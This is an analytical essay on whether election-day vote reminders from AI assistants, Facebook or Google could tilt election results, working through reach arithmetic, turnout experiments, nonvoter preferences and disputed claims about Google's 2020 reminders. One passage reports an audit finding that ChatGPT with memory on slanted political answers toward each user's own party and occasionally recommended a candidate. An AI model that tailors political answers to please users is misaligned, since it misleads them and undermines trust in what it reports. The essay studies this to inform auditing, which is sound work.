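Suppose the electorate has two equal halves, A and B, and the assistant reaches a share *a* of A and a share *b* of B. Its overall reach, *r*, is the average of the two shares, so *a* + *b* = 2*r*. The gap, *a* − *b*, is widest when the assistant reaches as many A supporters and as few B supporters as possible.

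If *r* is one half or less, all of the assistant's users could be A supporters. Then *b* is 0, *a* is 2*r*, and the gap is 2*r*. If *r* is more than one half, some users must be B supporters. The gap is then widest when *a* is 1, which makes *b* equal to 2*r* − 1 and the gap equal to 2(1 − *r*). The table converts these gaps into votes for a region of a million people, with a response of 0.4 points on both sides.

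| Overall reach | Largest possible gap in reach | Largest net vote effect |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 20 points | 400 |
| 25% | 50 points | 1,000 |
| 50% | 100 points | 2,000 |
| 75% | 50 points | 1,000 |
| 90% | 20 points | 400 |
| 99% | 2 points | 40 |

A system that reaches nearly everyone therefore can't have a large gap in reach between two equal halves of the electorate, whatever its users are like. This is a point in favour of very large systems, but it offers little reassurance about present ones. ChatGPT reaches 44 percent of adults, so its gap could in principle be as large as 88 points. The actual gap is small because its users are politically mixed, which could change. The limit on the gap becomes strict only when reach is far above half.

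The limit is also looser for small groups. An assistant that reaches 90 percent of the electorate could miss every member of a group that makes up the other 10 percent, such as people without an internet connection. If they all supported one party, the assistant would reach 80 percent of that party's supporters and 100 percent of the other's, which is the 20-point gap in the table.

Wider reach increases the effect of unequal response. In the earlier example, where the added voters split 72–28, reaching everyone instead of half of each party would double the net effect from about 880 votes to 1,760. When the nudge reaches everyone, the tilt comes entirely from differences in who responds.

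### One assistant or several

The limit on the gap in reach applies to one assistant in isolation. If several assistants had different users, they could tilt the vote in different directions and their effects could partly cancel out. An electorate that relies on a single assistant loses that protection.

Suppose a single assistant's reminder adds 400 net votes for one party, and nobody knows in advance which. Now replace it with four assistants of equal size, each adding 100 net votes for either party A or party B, with equal probability and independently of the others. All four favour the same party one time in eight, for a total of 400 votes. Half the time they split three to one, for a net 200 votes. The other three times in eight they split evenly, and the net effect is zero. On average, the four assistants shift the result by 150 votes in one direction or the other, compared with 400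 for the single assistant.

The smaller shift depends on the assistants' tilts being independent. In Pew's figures, people aged 65 and over are the least likely of any age group to use each of the five products in the table above. If one product's reminder favours a party because older people don't see it, reminders from the other four probably favour the same party for the same reason. Four assistants that all tilt the same way shift 400 votes in total, as a single assistant would.

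Computer scientists have studied a similar loss under the name "algorithmic monoculture", meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in a 2021 model of hiring that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all rank applicants with one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. When firms judge separately, one may spot a good applicant another overlooked, but a mistake in a shared ranking affects them all. Their model covers hiring, not voting, but in both cases errors can cancel out only if they are made separately. This is a reason to ask how alike the assistants are as well as how many there are.

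It isn't clear that any American assistant was dominant in this sense in 2026. About nine in ten chatbot users told Pew they use ChatGPT, but many use other assistants too. The shares for the seven products Pew asked about add up to 116 percent of adults, and only 49 percent use any chatbot, so the average user has more than two. A ChatGPT user who also uses Gemini could see both OpenAI's and Google's notices. Gemini's weekly reach in May was large enough for its tilt to offset ChatGPT's if the two ran in opposite directions, though nobody has shown that they do.

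### Detecting an effect from outside

Dominance also makes a tilt harder to measure. To find out what a reminder did, a researcher needs to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't. The 2010 Facebook experiment allowed this comparison because some users saw no reminder. If a dominant assistant shows its reminder to every user, the only people left for comparison are those who don't use it. They are older and poorer on average, so their turnout would differ even without the reminder. With several assistants of similar size, a researcher could at least compare users of one that sent a reminder with similar users of one that didn't.

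The effects are also small enough to require very large samples. Suppose turnout is about 60 percent and a reminder raises it by 0.4 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about 235,000 people in each group. Finding out whether the reminder worked better on one party's supporters would take even more people. A company with tens of millions of users can run such a study by withholding the reminder from a random few percent of them, but an outside researcher can't withhold it from anyone.

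Even establishing what users see is hard. Researchers usually audit an assistant by sending it questions through its API, the connection programmers use, which bypasses users' accounts and what the assistant has stored about them. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent ChatGPT political questions through each person's account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer's political slant without being shown the memory setting.

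With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. It recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. In one of these, it recommended the Democratic candidate to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The answer this user received with memory off was rated as balanced. The results are preliminary and concern answers to questions, not reminders. Because the slant follows each user's own politics, it would largely cancel out across an evenly divided set of users.

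The study still reveals a problem for outside auditors. An audit through the API would have missed this slant completely, because it involves no user whose past conversations could affect the answers. It would also miss an election notice that appears only in the consumer app. To check whether everyone sees the same thing, an auditor has to look at real accounts, with their owners' consent, and 160 accounts are far too few to measure an effect on turnout.

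## Who responds to a reminder to vote

In 2010, Facebook withheld its election-day reminder from a random group of its users, an experiment that outside researchers can't run. It is still the best evidence on how much a platform's message changes turnout, although it didn't measure which party gained.

### The 2010 Facebook experiment

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* reports an experiment on every American adult who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of that year's congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues divided these users at random into three groups. The largest group, of 60,055,176 people, saw a message that encouraged them to vote, placed above their friends' posts. It had a link for finding polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked the button, and pictures of up to six friends who had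 done so. Another 611,044 people saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,096 people saw no message.

About 20 percent of the people who saw their friends' pictures clicked "I Voted", compared with 18 percent of those who saw the message without pictures. But people may click the button because they want their friends to think of them as voters. To find out who had really voted, Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, which show whether a person voted but not for whom.

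Users who saw the pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no message. If the message had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. The version without the pictures had an estimated effect of 0.00 points.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 people directly. A rise of 0.39 points among 60 million people would be about 234,000 votes, but they counted only users they could match to a voting record, and scaled that number up from 13 states to the whole country. The estimate treats the effect on everyone else as zero, so the true number could be higher.

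An estimated 280,000 more votes came from the influence of close friends, the people with whom a user interacted most on Facebook. For each close friend who received the message with pictures, a user was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Other Facebook friends made no detectable difference. The average user had about ten close friends, so the estimate multiplies the effect per friend by about ten, and a small error in that effect would change the total a lot.

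"Election day is Tuesday" is closer to Facebook's message without pictures, because it gives the same kind of information and doesn't show people that their friends have voted. It also lacks that message's button and count. An assistant has no network of friends through which an effect could spread, although users might mention the reminder at home. In the closest published test, the best estimate of such a notice's effect on turnout is zero.

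That estimate is imprecise, because the two smaller groups were each about a hundredth the size of the main one. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.55 to +0.55 points. A plain notice could therefore raise turnout by the 0.4 points assumed in the examples above, and this experiment might not have detected it. But 0.4 points is a generous assumption, since that was the effect of the message with friends' faces.

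### The 2012 follow-up

Facebook ran a second experiment during the 2012 presidential election. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested two parts of the message separately. One was a banner at the top of the page that listed up to four friends who had reported voting, and the other was a set of stories further down about friends who had voted. Ninety-six percent of users got both parts and 1 percent got neither.

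The researchers matched 15.1 million users to voting records. Turnout was 74.08 percent in the group that got both parts and 73.91 percent in the group that got neither, a gap of 0.17 points that could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They calculate that the messages brought out 90,000 people directly and another 180,000 through close friends. Adjusting for past voting is a standard way to reduce noise, but the result would be more secure if it were clear without the adjustment.

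Phone notifications also complicated the comparison. The 2010 analysis included only people who opened Facebook on election day. In 2012, some users in the banner group also received a phone notification, which led people to open Facebook who otherwise wouldn't have. As a result, users who logged in with the banner differed in age from users who logged in without it. Jones and colleagues therefore compared everyone they had matched, including people who never opened the site that day. An AI company that sent its reminder as a phone notification would face the same problem, because the notification would change who opened the assistant.

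Both experiments depended on Facebook's cooperation. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2026) point out that each experiment had Facebook employees among its authors, and they know of no independent replication. The results may still be right, but the company controlled what researchers could test. For example, the 2012 experiment did not test a banner that left out friends, so it did not repeat the test most relevant to an assistant.

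### Why a plain notice may do little

Research on other impersonal appeals gives similar results. In Facebook experiments by Haenschen (2020), posts that tagged people by name and put social pressure on them to vote raised turnout by 15.8 to 24.3 points, while simply urging people to vote had no effect. The earlier advertising campaigns reviewed in *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) sometimes had small effects on turnout or worked only under certain conditions, but more often they had no effect. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* likewise contrasts mass emails, which do little or nothing, with personal visits, which work better. The text messages mentioned earlier show that a short impersonal reminder can have some effect, though a text message is harder to overlook than a line in an app.

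Any effect would probably be smaller in a major election. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, which re-analyses 240 field experiments, explains that researchers often choose local elections and primaries because an effect is easier to detect there. In midterm and presidential elections, voters are already paying attention and receive many other messages. An assistant's reminder of the date may help someone who has forgotten a school board election, but few people need one for a presidential election.

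Many people also don't vote for reasons that a date and a link don't address. Navigator Research's *Tuned In, Opted Out* (2026) describes a focus group of people who did not vote in the 2026 midterms, though they had followed the elections and could name candidates. Some had work or personal conflicts, others felt that politics did not affect them, and many disliked the candidates or the negative campaigning. A focus group can't represent all nonvoters, but these people would have learned little from a notice giving the date.

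### Likely and unlikely voters

A reminder can affect some people much more than others, and the average effect doesn't show these differences. Researchers often compare people by voting propensity, which is a person's probability of voting if nobody contacts them. Reminders might work best on people with a low propensity, since regular voters would probably vote anyway.

Enos and Fowler found the opposite in a 2014 study with Lynn Vavreck, which pooled 24 experiments on 1.2 million people. Researchers in these experiments had knocked on doors, sent letters or made phone calls. On average, contact raised turnout more among people who were already likely to vote, and these people tended to be older, whiter and wealthier. In one well-known experiment, a mailing that told people whether their neighbours had voted raised turnout by about 2 percentage points among the people least likely to vote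 and by nearly 12 among the most likely. Enos and Fowler suggest that likely voters are more likely to answer the door or the phone, and respond more once someone reaches them.

Kevin Arceneaux and David Nickerson had proposed a different model in *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?*, a re-analysis of 11 field experiments. They argue that contact mobilizes only people who are already close to voting, and that interest in the election determines who those people are. In a presidential election, someone who rarely votes may be close enough for a reminder to make the difference. In a quiet local election, the same person may not consider voting at all, while a fairly regular voter may be undecided. If this is right, the same reminder could bring out different kinds of people in different elections.

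Tomás-Valiente Jordá, Cinar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the differential mobilisation hypothesis*, criticised Enos, Fowler and Vavreck's method. The method assumed that the effect changes linearly with propensity to vote, so it could not show an effect that is largest at middling propensities. It also treated several messages from one experiment as separate experiments, even when they shared a control group.

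*Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality?* (Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues, 2025) collected individual records from 122 experiments with 256 treatments (particular letters, calls or visits) and sorted people into five bands by their estimated propensity to vote. Contact worked best in the middle bands. People in the lowest band were the hardest to reach, and those in the top bands responded least once reached, presumably because most would have voted anyway. This pattern appeared only in the American experiments. The paper found no difference between high-interest and low-interest elections, which counts against Arceneaux and Nickerson's model.

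Tomas-Valiente and colleagues also found that contact reduces turnout inequality on average, whereas Enos and Fowler had concluded that it widens the gap between likely and unlikely voters. Tomas-Valiente and colleagues define turnout inequality as the degree to which people with a high propensity to vote are over-represented among those who vote. The table gives their example of a contact that raises everyone's probability of voting by 6 points.

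| Voting propensity | Share of eligible people | Turnout without contact | Turnout with contact | Share of voters without contact | Share of voters with contact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–20% | 50% | 10% | 16% | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| 20–40% | 20% | 30% | 36% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 40–60% | 15% | 50% | 56% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| 60–80% | 10% | 70% | 76% | 23.3% | 21.1% |
| 80–100% | 5% | 90% | 96% | 15.0% | 13.3% |

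Overall turnout rises from 30 to 36 percent, an increase of a fifth. Turnout among the least likely voters rises from 10 to 16 percent, an increase of three fifths, so they become a larger share of the people who vote. A group's share of voters grows whenever its turnout rises by a larger proportion than overall turnout.

This can happen even if likely voters respond more. In another of the team's examples, contact raises turnout by 2 points in the lowest band, and the effect grows with each band to 4 points in the highest. The gap in turnout between the top and bottom bands widens from 80 to 82 points, as Enos and Fowler would expect, but the lowest band's share of voters still rises from 16.7 to 18.5 percent. The two teams' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Enos and Fowler measure the gap in turnout while the other team measures who makes up the electorate.

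The partisan effect also depends on how the people in each band vote, so neither measure gives it alone. In the table, half of the added voters come from the lowest band because half of the population is in it. Suppose that people with propensities below 40 percent favour party B by 20 points, while everyone else favours party A by 20 points. In a region of a million eligible people, the 6-point rise adds 42,000 voters from the two lower bands and 18,000 from the three higher ones, for a net gain of 4,800 votes for B. Now suppose that contact with the same audience instead raises turnout by 5 points in the three higher bands and does nothing in the lower two. This adds 15,000 voters, for a net gain of 3,000 votes for A.

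A plain notice would probably raise turnout by far less than 6 points. If turnout rose by 0.4 points for everyone, B's gain would fall from 4,800 votes to 320.

It isn't clear which pattern an assistant's notice would follow. Part of the difference between bands in the experiments comes from who answers the door or phone, while who sees an assistant's notice depends on how people use the product. Tomas-Valiente and colleagues found that contact worked best on people aged 55 to 75, with similar effects for men and women and for white and non-white people. An assistant reaches relatively few people in that age group.

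### A message that moved the two sides differently

These experiments mostly compare people by how likely they are to vote, not by which party they prefer. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) did compare people by political preference, but it tested openly partisan messages. Before the 2020 election, a left-leaning organisation called Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It used models to identify persuadable people in five closely contested states, and it withheld the advertisements from a random group of them. The analysis covers 1,999,282 people. Acronym targeted about 1.7 million of them, showing each person advertisements an average of 754 times.

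The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout, with an estimated fall of 0.06 points (confidence interval −0.30 to +0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whose scores suggested they leaned towards Biden, and fell by 0.3 points among those whose scores suggested they leaned towards Trump. The fall among Trump leaners could easily be chance, since its standard error is also 0.3 points. The 0.7-point difference between the two groups is stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 4 percent of the time.

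Even so, that difference comes from only one of several comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare people by party registration, but this was missing for 72 percent of them, so they also used the model's scores. They also looked for differences by age, race, gender and the closeness of the state. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the results from the original data in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* and found larger effects with a different statistical method. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* lists five small corrections, none of which changes a conclusion.

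The result does not transfer directly to a neutral reminder. Advertisements attacking Trump may give someone who leans towards him a reason to stay at home, but "Election day is Tuesday" gives nobody such a reason. The experiment is more useful for showing that a company testing a reminder could miss most of its effect by measuring only total turnout. Suppose a region has 500,000 people who lean towards each candidate, and everyone who votes follows their lean. If turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points on Biden's side and fell by 0.3 points on Trump's, Biden would gain 2,000 votes and Trump would lose 1,500. Total turnout would rise by only 500 votes, but the margin would shift by 3,500 in Biden's favour.

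### How the people who respond would vote

Even if a company knew who would respond to its reminder, it could not assume that they would vote as similar people had voted at the last election. Pew Research Center's *Nonvoters*, based on polling shortly before the 2012 election, found that people unlikely to vote preferred Barack Obama to Mitt Romney by 59 percent to 24, while likely voters were evenly split.

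By 2024 the Democratic lead among nonvoters had disappeared. Good Authority's *Trump also captured the support of those who stayed home* (2025) uses data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. Obama led among nonvoters by 20 points in 2012, a smaller lead than in Pew's poll. The Democratic lead shrank to 7 points in 2016 and 5 in 2020, and in 2024 Trump led Kamala Harris by 4. Education accounts for part of this change. About 80 percent of nonvoters have no college degree, and that group went from favouring Obama by 20 points to favouring Trump by 7.

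*Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (Hartig, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) found the same reversal in Pew surveys checked against official turnout records. People who did not vote in 2020 said they would have preferred Biden to Trump by 46 percent to 35. In 2024, nonvoters preferred Trump to Harris by 44 percent to 40. These are answers to a hypothetical question, and some people who hadn't thought much about the election may have just named the winner.

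People who start voting after missing an election are a better guide, because they cast a ballot. Hartig and colleagues found that in 2020 Biden won voters who had not voted in 2016 by 52 percent to 44, and that in 2024 Trump won voters who had not voted in 2020 by 52 percent to 45. Both groups include people who had been too young to vote in the previous election. Democrats regained the advantage in 2026. Political Wire's *Democrats Overwhelmingly Won Voters Who Skipped 2024* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis of that year's House elections, in which people who had not voted in their state in 2024 favoured Democrats by 30 points, compared with 11 points among people who had voted in 2024.

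The table shows the leads in percentage points, with D for Democrats and R for Republicans.

| Election | Nonvoters, Good Authority | Nonvoters, Hartig and colleagues | Voters who missed the previous presidential election |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2012 | D +20 | — | — |
| 2016 | D +7 | — | — |
| 2020 | D +5 | D +11 | D +8 |
| 2024 | R +4 | R +4 | R +7 |
| 2026 | — | — | D +30 |

Suppose that the same reminder goes to the same number of users in three elections and brings out 2,000 people each time, as in the earlier example. If they voted like the people in the last column, the Democrats would gain 160 net votes in 2020, the Republicans 140 in 2024 and the Democrats 600 in 2026.

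These figures are only a rough guide, because a reminder may bring out different people from those who return to voting on their own. They also show why old data can mislead. The 72–28 Democratic split among marginal voters in the earlier example comes from House elections between 2016 and 2020, and a company that applied it to the 2024 presidential election might have been wrong about which party a reminder would help.

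One reminder can help different parties in different contests on the same day. In 2024, nonvoters in the Cooperative Election Study preferred Trump for president but favored Democratic candidates for the House and Senate by 50 percent to 48. If a reminder had brought out a representative group of them, it would have added slightly to both Trump's lead and the Democrats' vote for Congress. Good Authority estimates that if every eligible American had voted, Trump's national lead would have grown from 1.5 to 2.6 points, and probably no Senate seat would have changed hands.

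The 2026 midterms are harder to interpret because the electorate changed in several ways at once. NPR's *How Gen Z voters helped fuel a blue wave for Democrats* (2026) reports that voters under 30 turned sharply against Republicans after moving toward them in 2024. The Associated Press's *Democrats reversed Donald Trump's inroads with Hispanic, Black and young voters* (2026) describes a similar shift among Hispanic and Black voters. Younger people are the most likely to use AI assistants, so a reminder in an assistant might have helped the Democrats.

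Many of Trump's supporters stayed home in the 2026 midterms. Direct Message News' *Who actually stayed home in the midterms* (2026) cites J.L. Partners polling in which 35 percent of Trump's 2024 voters did not vote in 2026 and 8 percent switched to the Democrats. In *Young, diverse voters showed up for midterms* (2026), the data scientist Lenny Bronner estimates that 75 percent of the Democrats' gains came from Republican voters staying home. AEI's *The Case of the Missing Trump Voters* (2026) puts more weight on voters who switched parties, so the exact share is disputed.

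The people who voted in 2026 after missing 2024 were strongly Democratic, but those who didn't vote in 2026 included about a third of Trump's 2024 voters. Some Harris voters also stayed home, and some Trump voters had turned against him. A reminder would probably have helped the Democrats if it had mainly brought out young people who had never voted, but it could have helped the Republicans if it had mainly brought out Trump voters who would otherwise have skipped the midterm. A company deciding in October whether to send it would not have known which group was more likely to respond.

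## Telling a uniform nudge from a selective one

The examples so far assume that every user gets the same reminder, but outsiders usually have only the company's word for that. A dispute over the vote reminders on Google's homepage in 2020 shows how hard this is to check.

### Digital gerrymandering

In a 2014 article in The New Republic, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagined Facebook selecting which users to prompt to vote by predicting their politics from the pages they "like". He defines "digital gerrymandering" as a site distributing information in a way that serves its own ideological agenda. A company that sends all its users the same reminder does not select recipients by their politics, even if its users lean towards one party.

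Zittrain thinks users would struggle to notice this kind of selection. When Google blacked out its homepage logo in 2012 to protest against a copyright bill, everyone could see it. But people have nothing to compare a personalised feed with, and those with the most reason to complain about a selective prompt never see it.

Nobody can detect the selection from the vote count either. In the earlier example of a region with a million people, a uniform reminder that reached 60 percent of party A's supporters and 40 percent of party B's gave A a net gain of 400 votes. A company could produce the same gain by showing the reminder to a fifth of A's supporters and none of B's, since 0.4 percent of 100,000 people is 400. The uniform reminder adds 2,000 voters in total and the selective one adds 400, but nobody outside the company knows what turnout would have been without a reminder. A difference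 of 1,600 votes in a million is too small to stand out from ordinary changes in turnout between elections, so telling the two cases apart requires finding out who saw the reminder.

### The claim about Google

Google has put voting reminders on its homepage for several elections. On election day in 2018, its logo read "Go Vote" and linked to a search page where people could enter their address to find their polling place, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doodle To Go Vote* (2018).

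The psychologist Robert Epstein, who co-wrote the paper cited above on the lack of independent replications of Facebook's experiments, runs panels of volunteers whose computers record what technology companies show them. The day after the 2020 election, he described his latest results to Senator Ron Johnson, who quoted them with two other Republican senators in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Johnson, Cruz and Lee, 2020). Epstein said that from 26 to 29 October, only the liberals on his panel received the vote reminder on Google's homepage, and that everyone on the panel received it from midnight on the 29th until the end of election day.

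Epstein believes he caused the change by sending his findings to a reporter at the *New York Post* on 29 October, assuming that Google could read the newspaper's email. In his later testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), he instead said that Google stopped sending partisan reminders on the day of the senators' letter. That letter is dated 5 November, two days after the election, so it cannot have caused a change that Epstein had dated to 29 October.

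He also objected to the reminder that everyone received, calling it in the letter "still a vote manipulation" because of the demographics of Google's users, though "far more benign" than the selective version. An abstract attached to his 2023 testimony calls this the "differential demographics effect". It occurs when a company sends the same content to a large audience containing groups of different sizes, knowing that the groups will respond differently. This produces a predictable margin between them, and neither users nor authorities can see anything unusual because everyone gets the same content.

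This is the same mechanism as in the formula above, except that the company knows what will happen. A uniform reminder adds the same votes whether or not the company can predict them, but calling it a manipulation implies that someone meant to produce the result. The reversals in nonvoters' preferences between 2020 and 2026 suggest that a company could easily guess wrong about which side a reminder would help. If nearly everyone uses Google, the limit on gaps in reach applies, so most of any tilt would have to come from who responds to the reminder rather than from who uses Google.

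### What the panel can show

Epstein's team recruits voters and, with their permission, installs software on their computers that sends the team the political content they see. The first panel, in 2016, had 95 members in 24 states. By December 2023 there were more than 13,000, in all 50 states. The 2020 panel covered Arizona, Florida and North Carolina. It had 733 members according to the senators' letter, or 773 according to the accompanying press release, which WisPolitics' *Ask Google CEO to explain apparent election-related disparities* (2020) reprinted.

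In an interview quoted in The Western Journal's *Expert*, Epstein said that every self-described liberal on his panel saw the reminder and no self-described conservative did. Asked whether he could have made a mistake, he said he couldn't be sure what people around the country were getting. His account in the letter does not give the number of liberals and conservatives on the panel, or how many in each group opened Google's homepage during those four days.

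Two users can see different pages for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Responses to Written Questions Submitted by Honorable John Thune to Maggie Stanphill*, Google attributed most differences between people's search results to location, language and the uneven spread of updates across its data centres. In *Questions for the Record for Karan Bhatia*, the company wrote that it runs thousands of search experiments a year, which would mean that some users see a feature before others. Both answers were about search results, but a homepage reminder could vary for similar reasons, or with the browser, the time of day or whether the user has signed in.

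None of these explanations fits a perfect split very well. If Google had introduced the reminder in Arizona first, conservatives there would have seen it and liberals in Florida would not have. If it had tested the reminder on a random half of its users, about half of each group would have seen it. An ordinary cause could produce a gap of 60 percent to 40 percent, but it could produce one of 100 percent to zero only if it happened to divide the panel exactly by politics.

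Deliberate targeting doesn't easily explain the split either, because Google would have had to guess every person's self-description correctly. If 200 liberals and conservatives opened the homepage and Google had a 99 percent chance of guessing each person's politics correctly, the panel would show a perfect split only about 13 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy, it would do so less than once in 25,000 tries.

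The split between liberals and conservatives could have come from how the data was collected, for example if the team recruited the two groups at different times or if its software recorded the homepage differently for each. A very small number of observations could also produce it. There is no evidence that any of this happened, but an outsider would need the raw records to rule it out, and no independent test of the reminder data appears to exist.

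### Google's answers and the critics

Google's clearest statements predate Epstein's claim. In the summer of 2020, Pichai told Congress that Google would not do any work to tilt things politically. He then wrote to Johnson and Lee that Google does not modify its products "to promote a particular political viewpoint" and would not do so for the coming election. The senators asked for a new answer by 12 November, but Google does not appear to have published one. Pichai's assurances would rule out a reminder sent only to liberals in order to help Democrats, but not a uniform reminder that happened to help Democrats, so they don't address Epstein's second complaint.

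Independent criticism of Epstein mostly concerns his earlier claim that biased search results moved millions of votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. PolitiFact (2019) found that his paper did not explain its methodology and that other academics doubted its findings. The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) cites a *New York Times* article in which Epstein said that he had studied what could happen if Google manipulated its results, but had not shown that it did. These criticisms are a reason to ask for the data behind the reminder claim, but they don't show that it is false. Some scholars share his broader concern. In the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019), Safiya Noble agrees that Google should not guide decisions such as how people vote, and calls for alternatives designed for the public interest.

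A later incident shows how a harmless fault can look partisan. On election day in 2024, searching Google for "Where can I vote for Harris?" showed a map for finding polling places, while the same search for Trump did not. Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation, rated the resulting accusation of bias false and reported that one post making it had more than 52 million views within a day. Google explained that its software had treated the Harris search as a question about a place because Harris is also the name of a county in Texas, according to MediaPost's *Google Debunks 'Where To Vote' Search Conspiracy*.

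Anyone could test that explanation by searching for "Vance", which is both the surname of Trump's running mate and a place name. If Google had been favouring Democrats, the map should not have appeared, but it did. The 2020 claim is much harder to test now, because the homepages people saw that week survive only in whatever records Google and Epstein kept.

### Where the 450,000 votes come from

In August 2024, Epstein told an Australian senator that a reminder on election day "can easily send 450,000 more votes" to one American candidate than to the other. He suggested the same would happen in Australia, according to Creighton's *Leading internet expert Robert Epstein believes Google meddles in Australian politics*. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so there are far fewer non-voters for a reminder to bring out.

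In the 2023 paper *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages*, Epstein, Tyagi and Wang imagine that Facebook had sent its 2016 election-day reminder only to Clinton's supporters. They estimate that this might have added more than 450,000 votes for her, which they call "a simple extrapolation" from Facebook's 2010 experiment. By their count, the message in that experiment brought out 340,000 voters, or 0.57 percent of the people who received it.

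At that rate, 450,000 extra votes would require the reminder to reach about 79 million Clinton supporters, more than the roughly 65.9 million people who voted for her in 2016. Bond and colleagues attributed only about 60,000 of the 340,000 votes, equal to 0.1 percent of recipients, to people who saw the message themselves. They attributed the other 280,000 to people whose close friends saw it. The extrapolation is also generous in counting all the friends' votes for Clinton, since some close friends of her supporters preferred Trump.

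The table shows how the net effect changes if the same number of reminders goes to people of mixed politics and the added voters split 60 to 40. The last row also leaves out the votes that came through friends.

| Who gets the reminder | Response | Partisan margin | Net vote effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 79 million Clinton supporters | 0.57 points | 100 points | 450,000 |
| 79 million people of mixed politics | 0.57 points | 20 points | 90,000 |
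| 79 million people of mixed politics, no effect through friends | 0.10 points | 20 points | 16,000 |

A uniform reminder would have to reach about 395 million people, more than live in the United States, to produce 450,000 net votes with a 60–40 split and the 0.57-point response. Even the figure in the last row may be too high for Google, because its homepage lacks the pictures of friends that seem to have made Facebook's message work.

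The same arithmetic casts doubt on Epstein's statement in the senators' letter that selective reminders, if Google sent them nationwide, "could shift millions of votes". At a response of 0.57 points, adding one million votes for one side takes about 175 million recipients, all on that side, which is more than the roughly 158 million people who voted for president in 2020. Many of the 500 million daily American views of Google's homepage that Epstein cites come from the same people. Seeing a reminder on several days might increase its effect, but the effect would have to be many times larger to shift millions of votes.

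A selective reminder could still decide a close election. If it raised turnout by only 0.1 percentage points, showing it to 10 million supporters of one candidate would add 10,000 votes, and Florida in 2000 was decided by 537 votes. But the 450,000 figure is not a sound estimate of the effect of a uniform reminder, which is how many listeners would have understood it in 2024.

### Reminders on a simulated Facebook

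Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) have since run their own experiment on reminders, reported in *The Social Media Effect (SME)*. They built an imitation of Facebook called Doodlebook and placed various vote reminders among the messages in its feed. The reminders significantly strengthened American voters' stated intentions to vote, by more than 40 percent under some conditions.

A 40 percent increase in the strength of people's intention to vote is very different from a 40-point increase in turnout. If people rated their intention on a scale from 0 to 10, a rise from 5 to 7 would be a 40 percent increase, but it might not produce any extra votes. Someone who was always going to vote can report a stronger intention after seeing a reminder, and so can someone who then stays at home. People in an experiment may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Text messages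 sent in 2018 by an organisation called NCO raised actual turnout by an average of 0.26 percentage points, according to VoteAmerica's overview.

What people report can also differ from what they do. For example, Facebook users clicked "I Voted" on a message that had no measurable effect on turnout. Stated intentions are more useful for choosing which message to try in a field experiment, since a wording that strengthens intentions is a better candidate than one that does not. Researchers could also check whether a reminder affects Democrats' and Republicans' intentions differently, but they would still need voting records to find out how many votes it added.

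### How to audit delivery

Google could have settled most of the 2020 dispute with its delivery logs. A useful log would record each time someone opened the homepage, whether the reminder appeared, and which rule or experiment determined that, along with the time, state, browser and sign-in status. An independent auditor could then check whether the rules used any information about politics, and whether liberals and conservatives in the same state, with the same browser and at the same hour, received the reminder equally often. In 2014, Zittrain proposed similar measures, including automatic audit trails that would show when a company uses personal data in a new way and a switch that lets users see their results without personalisation.

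The weakness of logs is that the company writes them. An outside panel can check them against what appeared on people's screens, provided its members are a random sample of voters rather than volunteers. Arizona, Florida and North Carolina record party registration, so an auditor there would not have to rely on people's descriptions of their own politics.

Such a panel does not need to be large. Suppose a reminder reaches 50 percent of one party's supporters and 40 percent of the other's. An auditor would need about 390 people from each party who opened the page to detect that gap as reliably as in the turnout calculation above, which required 235,000 people in each group. Epstein's panel of 733 was therefore close to the right size for studying delivery. Its weaknesses are how he chose and classified its members and the lack of outside access to the records.

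Auditors should also publish their plan before they collect data, a practice called pre-registration. Epstein's team preserved more than 400,000 pieces of content in 2020. Anyone who compares that many items across several days, states and political groups will find some striking gaps by chance. A pre-registered plan would specify which message the auditors will track and on which dates, who counts as a liberal or a conservative, and how large a gap they will treat as evidence of targeting.

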